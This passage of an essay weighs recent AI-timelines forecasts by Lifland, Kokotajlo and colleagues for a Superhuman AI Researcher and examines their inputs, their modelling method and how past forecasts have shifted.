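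The inputs are very uncertain. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 put the uplift at 4, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought was too low. If the true uplift in August was 1.04 and everything else stays the same, the wait rises to about 44 months and the date moves to 2030. A disagreement this large about the present would undermine most forecasts, but it moves this one by only two years. The threshold of 20 is also a guess, but as with the difficulty parameter, exponential growth limits how far a wrong guess moves the date.

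METR's report then led to much earlier forecasts within three months. Lifland and colleagues now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a successful pause would not show that they were wrong. The forecasters themselves argue for such a slowdown.

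The forecast draws on several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, depending on how one treats uncertainty in the inputs. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because so much of the data comes from one company, some of it from employees describing their own productivity.

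The group's full model gives the earliest date, a median of February 2027, but this result also deserves the most suspicion. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given a 1.7-fold speedup by November less than a 4% chance. To update the model, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which such a speedup occurred. This is the right procedure if the model was sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, the few remaining simulations have the same error. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match the figure of 1.2 for May, the predicted dates moved later.

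Their past forecasts are another reason for caution. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland reconstructed Kokotajlo's 2018 median for AGI as about 2070, which is between the insight formula's results for exponents of 1 and 2. Kokotajlo's median fell to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 by late 2022. By January 2026 it had risen to December 2030. Lifland's own median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 by that November. It was still January 2035 at the start of 2026, ten months before Lifland and the others gave at least a 35% chance that the same milestone would arrive before 2028.
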